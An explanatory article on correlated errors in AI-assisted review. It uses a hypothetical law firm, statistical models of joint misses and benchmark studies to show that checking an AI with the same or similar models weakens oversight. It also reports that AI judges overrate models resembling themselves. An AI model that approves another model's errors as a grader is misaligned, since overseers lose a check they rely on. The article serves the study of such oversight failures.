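# Correlated errors when human reviewers check AI output with the same AI

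## What a review chain is, and what makes a second check worth having

Correlated errors in AI review are mistakes that get past more than one check because the checks depend on the same AI model or on similar ones. They arise when a doctor, lawyer or engineer who must check an AI's output uses an AI to help. If the assisting AI is prone to the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft, its approval adds little, and the professional who relies on it may miss an error the check was meant to catch.

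A *review chain* is the sequence of checks that an output passes before anyone acts on it. The *first model* is the AI whose output is under review, and the *consulted model* is the AI that a human reviewer asks for help. They can be the same model. Review chains tend to end with a person, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, attributes this to accountability. Somebody has to answer for the result, so any check done by an AI needs a further check, until a human reviewer does the checking. If that reviewer asks an AI for the verdict, the verdict needs checking too.

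A hypothetical law firm uses an AI to draft letters of advice. A tenant facing eviction asks how long there is to appeal, and the AI drafts a letter that gives 30 days, when the law allows 21. The solicitor checking the letter pastes it into a new session of the same AI and asks whether the advice is right. The AI replies that it is. The firm requires a second signature, so a partner who has not spoken to the solicitor checks the letter the same way, gets the same reply, and countersigns. The tenant files the appeal on day 25, four days late.

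The firm's file contains a draft, a check and a countersignature. How many separate judgements these represent depends on what the two lawyers did besides consulting the model. If each would have signed whatever the model approved, and the model would have approved this letter every time, all three represent a single judgement. If the partner had read the statute, there would have been at least two. Most real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases, and their *deference* is the probability that they adopt the consulted model's verdict instead of forming their own.

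Philosophers who write about expert testimony have also disagreed about how to count experts who agree. Zach Barnett, in a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, proposes that the answer depends on whether one should have expected in advance that they would agree. If anyone could have predicted with certainty that they would all reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's belief, however many of them there are. On this view, the partner's signature added no evidence, assuming full deference and a model that always gives the same answer. Alvin Goldman had earlier relied on a stricter-sounding principle, that an opinion which depends on another adds nothing to it. David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this principle is not true in general. His objection has some force here, because few lawyers defer completely. If a solicitor would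 have questioned 300 days but not 30, her signature is still evidence that the cruder errors are absent.

### What it means for errors to be independent

Every check has a *miss rate*, the share of real errors that it fails to catch. Two checks are statistically *independent* when knowing that one missed an error doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. Suppose the solicitor and the partner each miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, about one error in a hundred gets past both. But if the partner misses exactly the errors that the solicitor misses, one in ten still gets through, and the countersignature adds no protection. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two checkers fail on the same items more often than their separate miss rates would produce by chance. It usually shows up as *false agreement*, where both checkers accept the same false claim.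 False agreement is hard to spot because the file looks the same as it would if two careful people had confirmed a correct letter.

The value of a second check is its chance of catching an error that got past the earlier steps, and that takes competence as well as a different pattern of failure. A partner who approved letters by tossing a coin would be independent of everyone, but he would stop half the sound letters and his objections would carry no information. A model that is much better at law than the first may be worth consulting even if some of their errors overlap.

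Two human reviewers are not perfectly independent either. Some questions are hard for everybody, and people who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI that writes, defends and tests software, acknowledges this and treats independence as a property of a pair of checkers rather than of a single checker. The partner's errors may be independent of those in a trainee's draft but closely correlated with those in an AI's draft if he uses that AI to check it. Ghanem expects a person and a model to share fewer errors than two models do, because they learned by different processes from different material, but thinks this should be measured in each case. A human's presence in the chain is therefore weak evidence that its checks are independent.

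### Separate offices, same mistakes

Institutions usually consider a check independent if the checker works in another department or for another employer, or has not seen the colleague's answer. This is *organisational independence*, and it is a reasonable proxy for statistical independence when people check using their own judgement. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines an independent second check as one in which two people verify the information separately, neither knowing the other's result. The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately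 verified and confirmed" it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The solicitor and the partner would pass the pharmacists' test, because they worked on different floors, never spoke, and neither knew what the other had found. Two officials who each checked the same identification with the same AI could likewise satisfy the wording of Article 14. In both cases, two separate people take their judgement from the same source.

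Ghanem makes the point about whole organisations. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, covers technical, managerial and financial independence between the checker and the developer. Two companies can have all three and still share blind spots because they license the same model. The older rules still guard against a manager who pressures a checker or a colleague who drops a hint. But they were written when a second person meant a second source of judgement. If both people use the same AI, that may no longer be true, even when they follow every rule.

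Researchers studied this question before language models existed. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed that several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions would rarely share a fault. John Knight and Nancy Leveson later put this to a well-known test. Aviation researchers described *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers later documented this bias among doctors advised by automated systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formally modeled what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They named this condition *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which a single pathogen can destroy. Bommasani,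 Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to include similar systems, such as those built from the same training data or base model. The wider sense fits professionals who each consult one of a handful of chatbots. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, raises the concern that if many forecasters privately consult a few models before making up their minds, the crowd's diversity can shrink from the number of people to the number of models, or lower if the models resemble each other.

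### How a reviewer comes to depend on AI

A reviewer can depend on AI by seeing its verdict before forming her own, by asking the model that wrote the draft, or by asking a similar model. The solicitor did two of these at once, but each works differently and needs a different remedy.

The solicitor read "30 days" before she had worked out a figure herself. After that she was looking for a mistake in the 30, which is easier to do badly than working out the number. The same problem occurs in hospitals when people check each other's work. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* contrasts an independent double check with a "primed" one, in which one person suggests to the other what the check should find. The danger is confirmation bias. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* explains that people who prepare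 a medicine and then check it themselves are likely to see only what they expect.

An AI's verdict can prime a reviewer in the same way, and automation bias can add to the effect. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that this bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. Their review predates chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, assured prose makes the problem worse, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

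This form of dependence can arise even when the consulted model does not resemble the first one, because the reviewer adopts the errors of whichever AI she reads. She can avoid much of it by writing down her own answer before she looks at the AI's.

**Asking the same model.** A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the program to predict huge quantities of existing text, then adjust them with further training so that the model follows instructions and gives acceptable answers. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so two sessions with the same model use the same ones, no matter who opens them or where.

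*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) divides independence into parts. A reviewing model can lack access to the conversation that produced the draft, have no memory of earlier rounds of review, and work outside any hierarchy that would push it towards the author's view. A developer can arrange all of this with one model, but its training data, weights and systematic biases stay the same. The solicitor's new session removed the drafting conversation but left these unchanged.

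A second check in a fresh session is worth something because answers vary from session to session, partly because the program usually picks at random among likely words and partly because earlier remarks in a conversation influence later ones. If 30 days was a slip of this sort, a fresh session had a fair chance of catching it. But if the model's weights make 30 the likelier answer, perhaps because most web pages about such appeals predate a change in the law, the model will tend to write 30 when it drafts and accept 30 when it checks. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, calls an AI author and an AI reviewer from one family "two samples from the same prior", a prior being the expectations that a system brings to a question before it sees the evidence. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, weighing yourself again may correct for how you stood the first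 time but won't correct the scale's error.

A more careful solicitor might have checked with another company's AI, as people with legal problems already do. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, describes users who compare answers from systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. One user spoke of making the models "argue with each other". How much this helps depends on how different the models are, which product names don't reliably show. A *model family* is a group of models that come from one developer or one base model and share data, weights or training methods, and one family can appear under several brands. For example, Zietsman used a version of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, that ran on a model from Anthropic's Claude family. A developer who used it to check Claude's code would have been checking with a model from the same family, despite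 using a different supplier.

Models from different families can also be alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the likely reasons: developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, use the same broad design (the transformer), train the model to predict the next piece of text, and then use similar methods to shape its behaviour. The overlap in data is hard to inspect because companies do not disclose all their training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) infers it from how closely rival companies' models match in the book passages they have memorised.

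Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that similar answers originate in the initial training on raw text, and that later training mostly reveals or amplifies the similarity. If they are right, a company could not easily make its model a better second opinion by adjusting it at the end of training. But their argument concerns open-ended writing, where there is no wrong answer, and models that write alike do not necessarily make the same errors.

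A second company's model can still be a useful check. As Song notes, a different developer guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors, so whether the errors are less correlated has to be measured. Independence is also a matter of degree. According to Ghanem, changing the vendor changes the training procedure and some of the model's ancestry, but typically not the overlap in public data. If the appeal period changed last spring and both models learned mainly from older pages, the second company's AI may well confirm the old 30-day figure too.

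### Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

Checking the letter against the statute would have saved the tenant's appeal. An *outside check* compares a claim with something other than a language model's opinion, such as a court database, a test result, a measurement or a formal proof. Zietsman separates this benefit from that of using a reviewer from another model family, which lowers the correlation between the author's errors and the reviewer's but doesn't supply anything known to be correct to compare the work with. Two rival models reading the tenant's letter would both compare it with their own predictions, while a partner with the statute open can compare it with the law. The partner has to read the statute himself, because an AI's assurance that the statute specifies 30 days is only more model output.

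An outside check settles only the property it tests. Ghanem says this limited coverage is the weakness of automatic code analysers and formal proofs. The statute settles the number of days in the letter, but the firm still needs two lawyers who have each thought about whether the tenant has good grounds for an appeal or would do better to negotiate with the landlord.

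## The arithmetic of checks that fail together

The wrong letter reached the tenant because the AI, the solicitor and the partner all failed on it. How often that happens across a firm's letters depends on how often each fails and how much their failures overlap.

Suppose half of the firm's letters are routine and half are hard. The AI makes an error in 2% of the routine letters and 18% of the hard ones. A lawyer who checks the letters without any AI misses 5% of the errors in routine letters and 35% of those in hard ones. In total, 3.2% of letters go out wrong, and nearly all of these are hard letters, where the AI makes more errors and the lawyer misses a larger share of them. Multiplying the averages across the two kinds of letter, a 10% error rate for the AI and a 20% miss rate for the lawyer, would give only 2%.

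Ghanem puts this in general form. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI makes an error on item x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses such an error. If one party's slip on a given item has no bearing on the other's, an error occurs and escapes there with probability b(x) × t(x). The average over all items is

escape probability = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over items, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far b and t rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is 1.2 percentage points.

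The covariance is positive whenever the same items are hard for both the AI and the checker. If the AI is more likely to err on the harder of any two items, and the checker is more likely to miss that error, the differences in the two probabilities have the same sign, so their product is positive. The average of that product over all pairs of items is twice the covariance. Ghanem expects a larger covariance when the same model writes and checks, as with the 30-day figure.

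The underlying result comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the kind of system that Chen and Avizienis had proposed, which runs several separately written versions of one program. They modeled each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write, and defined θ(x) as the share of these that fail on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this probability equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, unless every input is equally hard.

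Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together in 26% of tosses instead of 25%, although neither affects the other.

The gap is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close. It can be much larger when most items are easy and a few are very hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of possible programs to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, over a hundred times higher. Checking a very capable AI may be a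 similar problem if its few remaining errors are mostly on questions that are hard for everyone.

### Twenty-seven programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

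Littlewood and colleagues consider this an incomplete argument against using several programs, although people have often cited it as one. Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable the programs would be in groups of three that went with the majority answer. On average, the trios were about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. So redundancy was worth having, but nobody could have judged a particular trio by the average.

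Separate teams can still make the same mistakes if they work in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) therefore considers *forced diversity*, where a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, and the extra term in the formula becomes the covariance between the two patterns. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. When each method does well on the inputs that are hard for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood extends the argument to redundant systems more generally in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

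Littlewood and colleagues know of no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experimental data and found a positive one among Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. A smaller positive covariance is still an improvement if the second method is reliable enough, but if method B is much less reliable than A, one program from each method can do worse than two programs made with A.

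Having a lawyer check an AI's letter by her own methods is a form of forced diversity. The firm hopes she will do well where the AI does badly. If she asks an AI to check the letter instead, the firm loses some of that diversity.

### Measuring the overlap between two checkers

Few offices could estimate how hard each item is. It is easier to take a set of false claims and record which ones each checker accepted. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the rate of false agreement, FA, from three numbers. Two of them, p₁ and p₂, are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. The third, ρ, is their error correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent:

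FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

If the solicitor and the partner each miss one error in ten, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of 0.3 raises the joint misses from 1% to 3.7%. Most of these joint misses come from the correlation, because the product of two good checkers' miss rates is tiny. The product is larger for poor checkers and accounts for most of their joint misses. Two checkers who each miss half of all errors would jointly miss 25% if they were independent and 32.5% at a correlation of 0.3.

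Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more independent checker can therefore be worse if it is also less accurate. Suppose the firm replaces the partner with someone who misses 40% of errors, independently of the solicitor. The new pair misses 4% of errors, slightly more than the 3.7% that the solicitor and partner missed.

If nobody has measured the correlation, the miss rates alone still limit how large the overlap can be. These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*:

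max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper bound on two checkers' joint miss rate is the miss rate of the better one. The lower bound matters only for poor checkers. If one misses 70% of errors and the other 60%, at least 30% must get past both. Checkers that miss 10% and 5% of errors would jointly miss 0.5% if their misses were independent, but they could jointly miss as many as 5%. So even when each checker's accuracy is known, the joint miss rate could be ten times the rate under independence.

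The bounds also make correlations harder to interpret. At that 5% maximum, the weaker checker misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing to the stronger check. Yet the correlation is only about 0.69, because checkers with different miss rates can't have a correlation of 1. A firm would be wrong to take 0.69 to mean that about a third of the second check was still independent.

For a larger panel, a common summary is the *effective number of checks*, the number of fully independent checks that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use. With k checks and an average correlation of ρ between them, it is

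effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k. If the measurements have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The effective number is the count of independent measurements that would give the same variance, and it can't exceed 1/ρ however many checks are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models with an average correlation of 0.39 and got an effective number of 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

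The formula assumes that all pairs of checks are about equally correlated and that someone averages the votes or scores. If a single objection is enough to stop a letter, the rate at which all the checks miss the same error matters more, and the effective number of checks is only a rough guide to that rate.

### The human and the aid as one system

So far each checker has formed a separate judgement, but once a reviewer consults an AI, her miss rate depends partly on the AI's. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi modelled this for breast X-rays in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). In their example, software marks features on the X-ray for the doctor to examine. They treated the doctor and the software as two parts of one system, each able to make up for the other's failures.

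Their simplest model had the two search the film in parallel, so that a suspicious feature went unnoticed only if both missed it. They found this unsuitable, partly because doctors may search differently once they have the software's marks in front of them. Their alternative divides the cases by whether the software was right:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails when the aid is right) + P(aid is wrong) × t

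Here t is the reader's failure rate when the aid is wrong minus her failure rate when it is right. If t is 0, her success is unrelated to the aid's, and if t is 1, she is right exactly when the aid is. Under the formula, even a perfect aid can't reduce her failure rate below her rate when the aid is right.

A numerical example in the paper, with invented but realistic values, shows why averages can mislead. On easy cases the software misses 7% of cancers, and the reader fails 18% of the time when it misses and 14% when it doesn't. On difficult cases the software misses 41%, and the reader's failure rates are 90% and 40%. If nine cases in ten are easy, the reader fails on 18.9% of all cases. Cutting the software's miss rate tenfold on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, because t, the difference between the reader's two failure rates, is just 0.04 for those cases. The same improvement on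 the rarer difficult cases, where t is 0.5, lowers it to 17.1%.

A high t doesn't prove that the reader follows the aid. Strigini and colleagues note that if a group of cases contains easy ones that the reader and the software both get right and hard ones that both get wrong, t will be high even if the reader ignores the software. They also warn that t may change when the software improves, since readers may become less attentive. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) later developed a method for detecting when an aid makes some decisions worse, which the usual assessments can miss.

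### A simple model of consultation

A simplified version of this model fits the law firm. The numbers are an illustration chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements.

The first model makes an error in 10% of letters. A reviewer working alone misses m = 20% of those errors. The consulted model misses a share c of them, meaning that it approves the wrong letter. With probability d = 50% the reviewer adopts the consulted model's verdict, and otherwise she relies on her own judgement, which the verdict doesn't affect. Her miss rate is

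(1 − d)m + dc

In Strigini and colleagues' terms, t equals d. The reviewer misses 10% of errors when the consulted model is right, all of them when she relied on her own judgment, and 60% when the model is wrong.

Now let a second reviewer, just like the first, check the same letters. If both consult the same model and get the same verdict, they both miss an error with probability

c × (d + (1 − d)m)² + (1 − c) × ((1 − d)m)²

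which with these numbers is 0.36c + 0.01(1 − c). The table gives the share of all letters that go out wrong, assuming that either reviewer can stop a letter.

| Consultation | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Same model for both, c = 15% | 1.75% | 0.625% |
| Two unrelated models, c = 15% each | 1.75% | 0.31% |
| Same model for both, c = 70% | 4.5% | 2.55% |

When c is 15%, the consulted model finds these errors better than the reviewers do, and each reviewer improves by using it. But the pair gets worse, letting over 50% more wrong letters reach clients. A firm that tested its lawyers one at a time would conclude that the AI was helping. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

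The pair gets worse because the shared verdict creates the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Both reviewers find an error hard to catch when the verdict is wrong and easy when it is right. The resulting covariance adds d²c(1 − c) to the rate of joint misses, or 3.2% of errors when c is 15%. Two separate consultations would let 3.1% through, so sharing one model roughly doubles the joint misses, even though the correlation between the reviewers is only about 0.22.

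One reviewer gains from consulting whenever c is below m, here 20%, however much or little she defers. The pair gains only if

c < m²(2 − d) / (d + 2(1 − d)m)

which comes to about 8.6%. This threshold does depend on deference. If the reviewers rarely adopt the verdict, it is close to 20%. If they always adopt it, it falls to 4%, because the consulted model has then replaced both reviewers and must do as well as the two of them did together.

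These thresholds apply to c as measured on the first model's own errors, and a model's general accuracy can be a very poor guide to that. Suppose the consulted model is the first model and always gives the same answer to the same question. It misses every error under review, because those errors are exactly the letters it gets wrong. Its 90% accuracy across all letters might suggest that it would miss only about 10% of errors. With c at 100%, 6% of letters go out wrong with one reviewer and 3.6% with two. The 3.6% is nine times the rate when the two reviewers consult nothing. In practice a model's answers vary, so c would usually be lower, but tests on errors that people planted or another model made would still not measure c.

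The model counts only wrong letters that get through, not false alarms, so a consulted AI that rejected every letter would have a perfect c of zero and be useless. The model also assumes that reviewers defer equally to approvals and objections, which greatly affects the result. If c stays at 15% but reviewers adopt 90% of objections and only 30% of approvals, perhaps because an objection gives them something specific to look up, just 0.29% of letters get past the pair, fewer than without the AI. If they adopt 30% of objections and 90% of approvals, 1.4% do. A firm could gain a lot by having its lawyers use AI to look for problems but not treat its approval as a reason to sign.

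Assuming that the unaided reviewers fail independently makes consultation look worse. If their own errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would let through 0.72% of letters without the AI instead of 0.4%. Sharing a model with c at 15% would then let through about 0.7%, a very slight improvement, because the AI's verdict would replace some judgements that were already correlated. At that value of c, whether consultation helps or harms the pair depends on how independent the two reviewers were to begin with. With c at 70%, consultation would still do harm, since 2.6% of letters would get through.

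### Panels that vote

Some institutions have larger groups decide by majority vote. The usual argument for this is the *jury theorem* that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

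Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argue that the independence condition fails whenever something besides the truth influences several voters. For example, if sunshine makes every juror view the defendant more favorably, the jurors' errors are correlated even if they never speak to each other. In the extreme case where most voters follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than that leader. An AI that all the voters consult is also a common influence on their votes.

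One can restore independence by considering only cases where the common cause is the same. In the consultation model, that cause is the AI's verdict, so reviewers are independent once the verdict is fixed. But then they are not always more likely to be right than wrong. When the AI wrongly approves a letter, each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving it too, so the theorem works in reverse and the majority of a large group of reviewers is almost certain to be wrong. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a "fundamental tension" between the independence of voters and their competence.

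Consulting the same model limits the benefit of adding reviewers, even in small panels. Suppose a letter goes out if most reviewers approve it, and they all consult one model whose miss rate, c, is 15%. A single reviewer misses 17.5% of errors, and a panel of five or seven misses about 11%. Beyond seven reviewers, the figure rises again towards the model's own 15%. Seven reviewers who consult nothing would miss about 3%, and larger panels of such reviewers would miss even fewer.

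Eckhardt and Lee had found the same pattern in software. In one of their examples, reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added, because on some inputs most of the possible programs failed. An encyclopedia entry also called *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which a limited, possibly small group is best, or in which even very large groups remain fallible.

The firm can avoid this reversal by letting any one reviewer stop a letter, though this will also stop more correct letters. Under that rule, every extra reviewer reduces the number of errors that get through. But once the AI has approved a wrong letter, each extra reviewer who consults it has only a 40% chance of catching the error, compared with 80% for one who doesn't consult it.

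## How often AI models make the same mistakes, and why

Whether the law firm gains from consulting an AI depends mostly on c, the share of the first model's errors that the consulted model misses. The best available evidence on c is indirect and comes from studies that give many models the same *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and compare their wrong answers. These studies measure how often models make the same mistakes when each answers the questions itself. That only approximates c, because a reviewer usually shows the consulted model a draft first.

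### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using answers from two public leaderboards. The AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong.

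Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Every pair on the leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

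It matters whether the models' wrong answers match, because two different answers alert the reviewer to a possible error even if both are wrong. If the draft gives the tenant 30 days and a second model's answer is 14, the solicitor has a reason to check the statute. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an estimate of c. If a second model were wrong on half of the questions the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would repeat 30% of the first model's errors.

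Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. When two Meta models, one of which adds vision to a closely related language model, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, made by the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that these two were related, so a reviewer who used one to check the other would have believed she was getting an independent opinion.

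More accurate models' mistakes also overlapped more. On Helm, the expected match rate was about 13 points higher when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, and a shared company and a shared base architecture each added 7 or 8.

### Agreement beyond chance

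Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a model that barely prefers B to C counts differently from one that is sure of B. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the right option, and every question has n options, it equals

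a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend holds, people may rely more on AI checks while those checks become less independent.

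Both research groups then looked at AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues treated each judge's own answers as correct, so a model gained credit for errors it shared with the judge and lost credit where it was right and the judge was wrong. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. If a solicitor asks an older model about a better model's draft, the older model could approve errors the two models share and object to correct advice.

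Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which were scored against an answer key, by 51% to 41%. After a correction for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The correction was needed because more accurate models tend to resemble a good judge more, which could have explained the higher scores.

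### Nine models and a hundred people

The panel of nine models that Kohli found to be worth 2.18 votes came from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges.

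The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that a panel of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets, using a simulation that drew ten of the hundred labels available for each item. The comparison favours the humans because the same hundred people supplied the answer key, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct. People are probably more independent than these models, but by less than the figures suggest.

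### The same model, or a different one

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bought shares in whichever of two answers they rated as true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten traders equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

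Traders could see the current price, so some of them may have followed the others. Begin and colleagues therefore also ran Llama and three other small models outside the market. Errors from two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Errors from runs of different models had a correlation of 0.40. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar difference among larger models of roughly equal accuracy.

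These correlations give rough values of c. If two runs each have an error rate of p, the formula for false agreement implies that the second is wrong on a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the first one's errors. At an error rate of 30%, about Llama's in this test, c is 78% for the same model and 58% for a different one. Both are far above the 20% at which a single reviewer in the law firm example stops gaining from consultation. These values probably overstate c for ordinary work, because the test had only two options, so any two wrong answers match, and its questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions.

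Changing to another company's model within a panel makes much less difference than changing from the same model to a different one:

| Comparison | More similar pair | Less similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice or different models, Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Same model twice or different models, Chen | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Same family or different families, Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Same family or different families, easier questions, Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
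| Same family or different families, harder questions, Chen | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop in correlation, from 0.36 within model families to 0.26 between them, but the rate of false agreement barely changed.

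### Why models share mistakes

Developers use overlapping data, shared base models and similar training methods, and they may also train one model on another's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Each of these practices could make models' errors overlap, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A shared base model is the explanation with the clearest observational support. For example, the Meta pair matched on 97% of shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After controls, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended largely on near-duplicate models such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. But models with a common base usually also share a developer, training data and later training, so these comparisons can't isolate the base model's effect.

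Begin and colleagues tested the effect of *preference optimisation*, a later stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. They compared publicly released versions of the research institute AllenAI's Tulu 3 models from before and after this step. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. In another pair of models with the same starting weights, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, although the starting model was barely better than chance.

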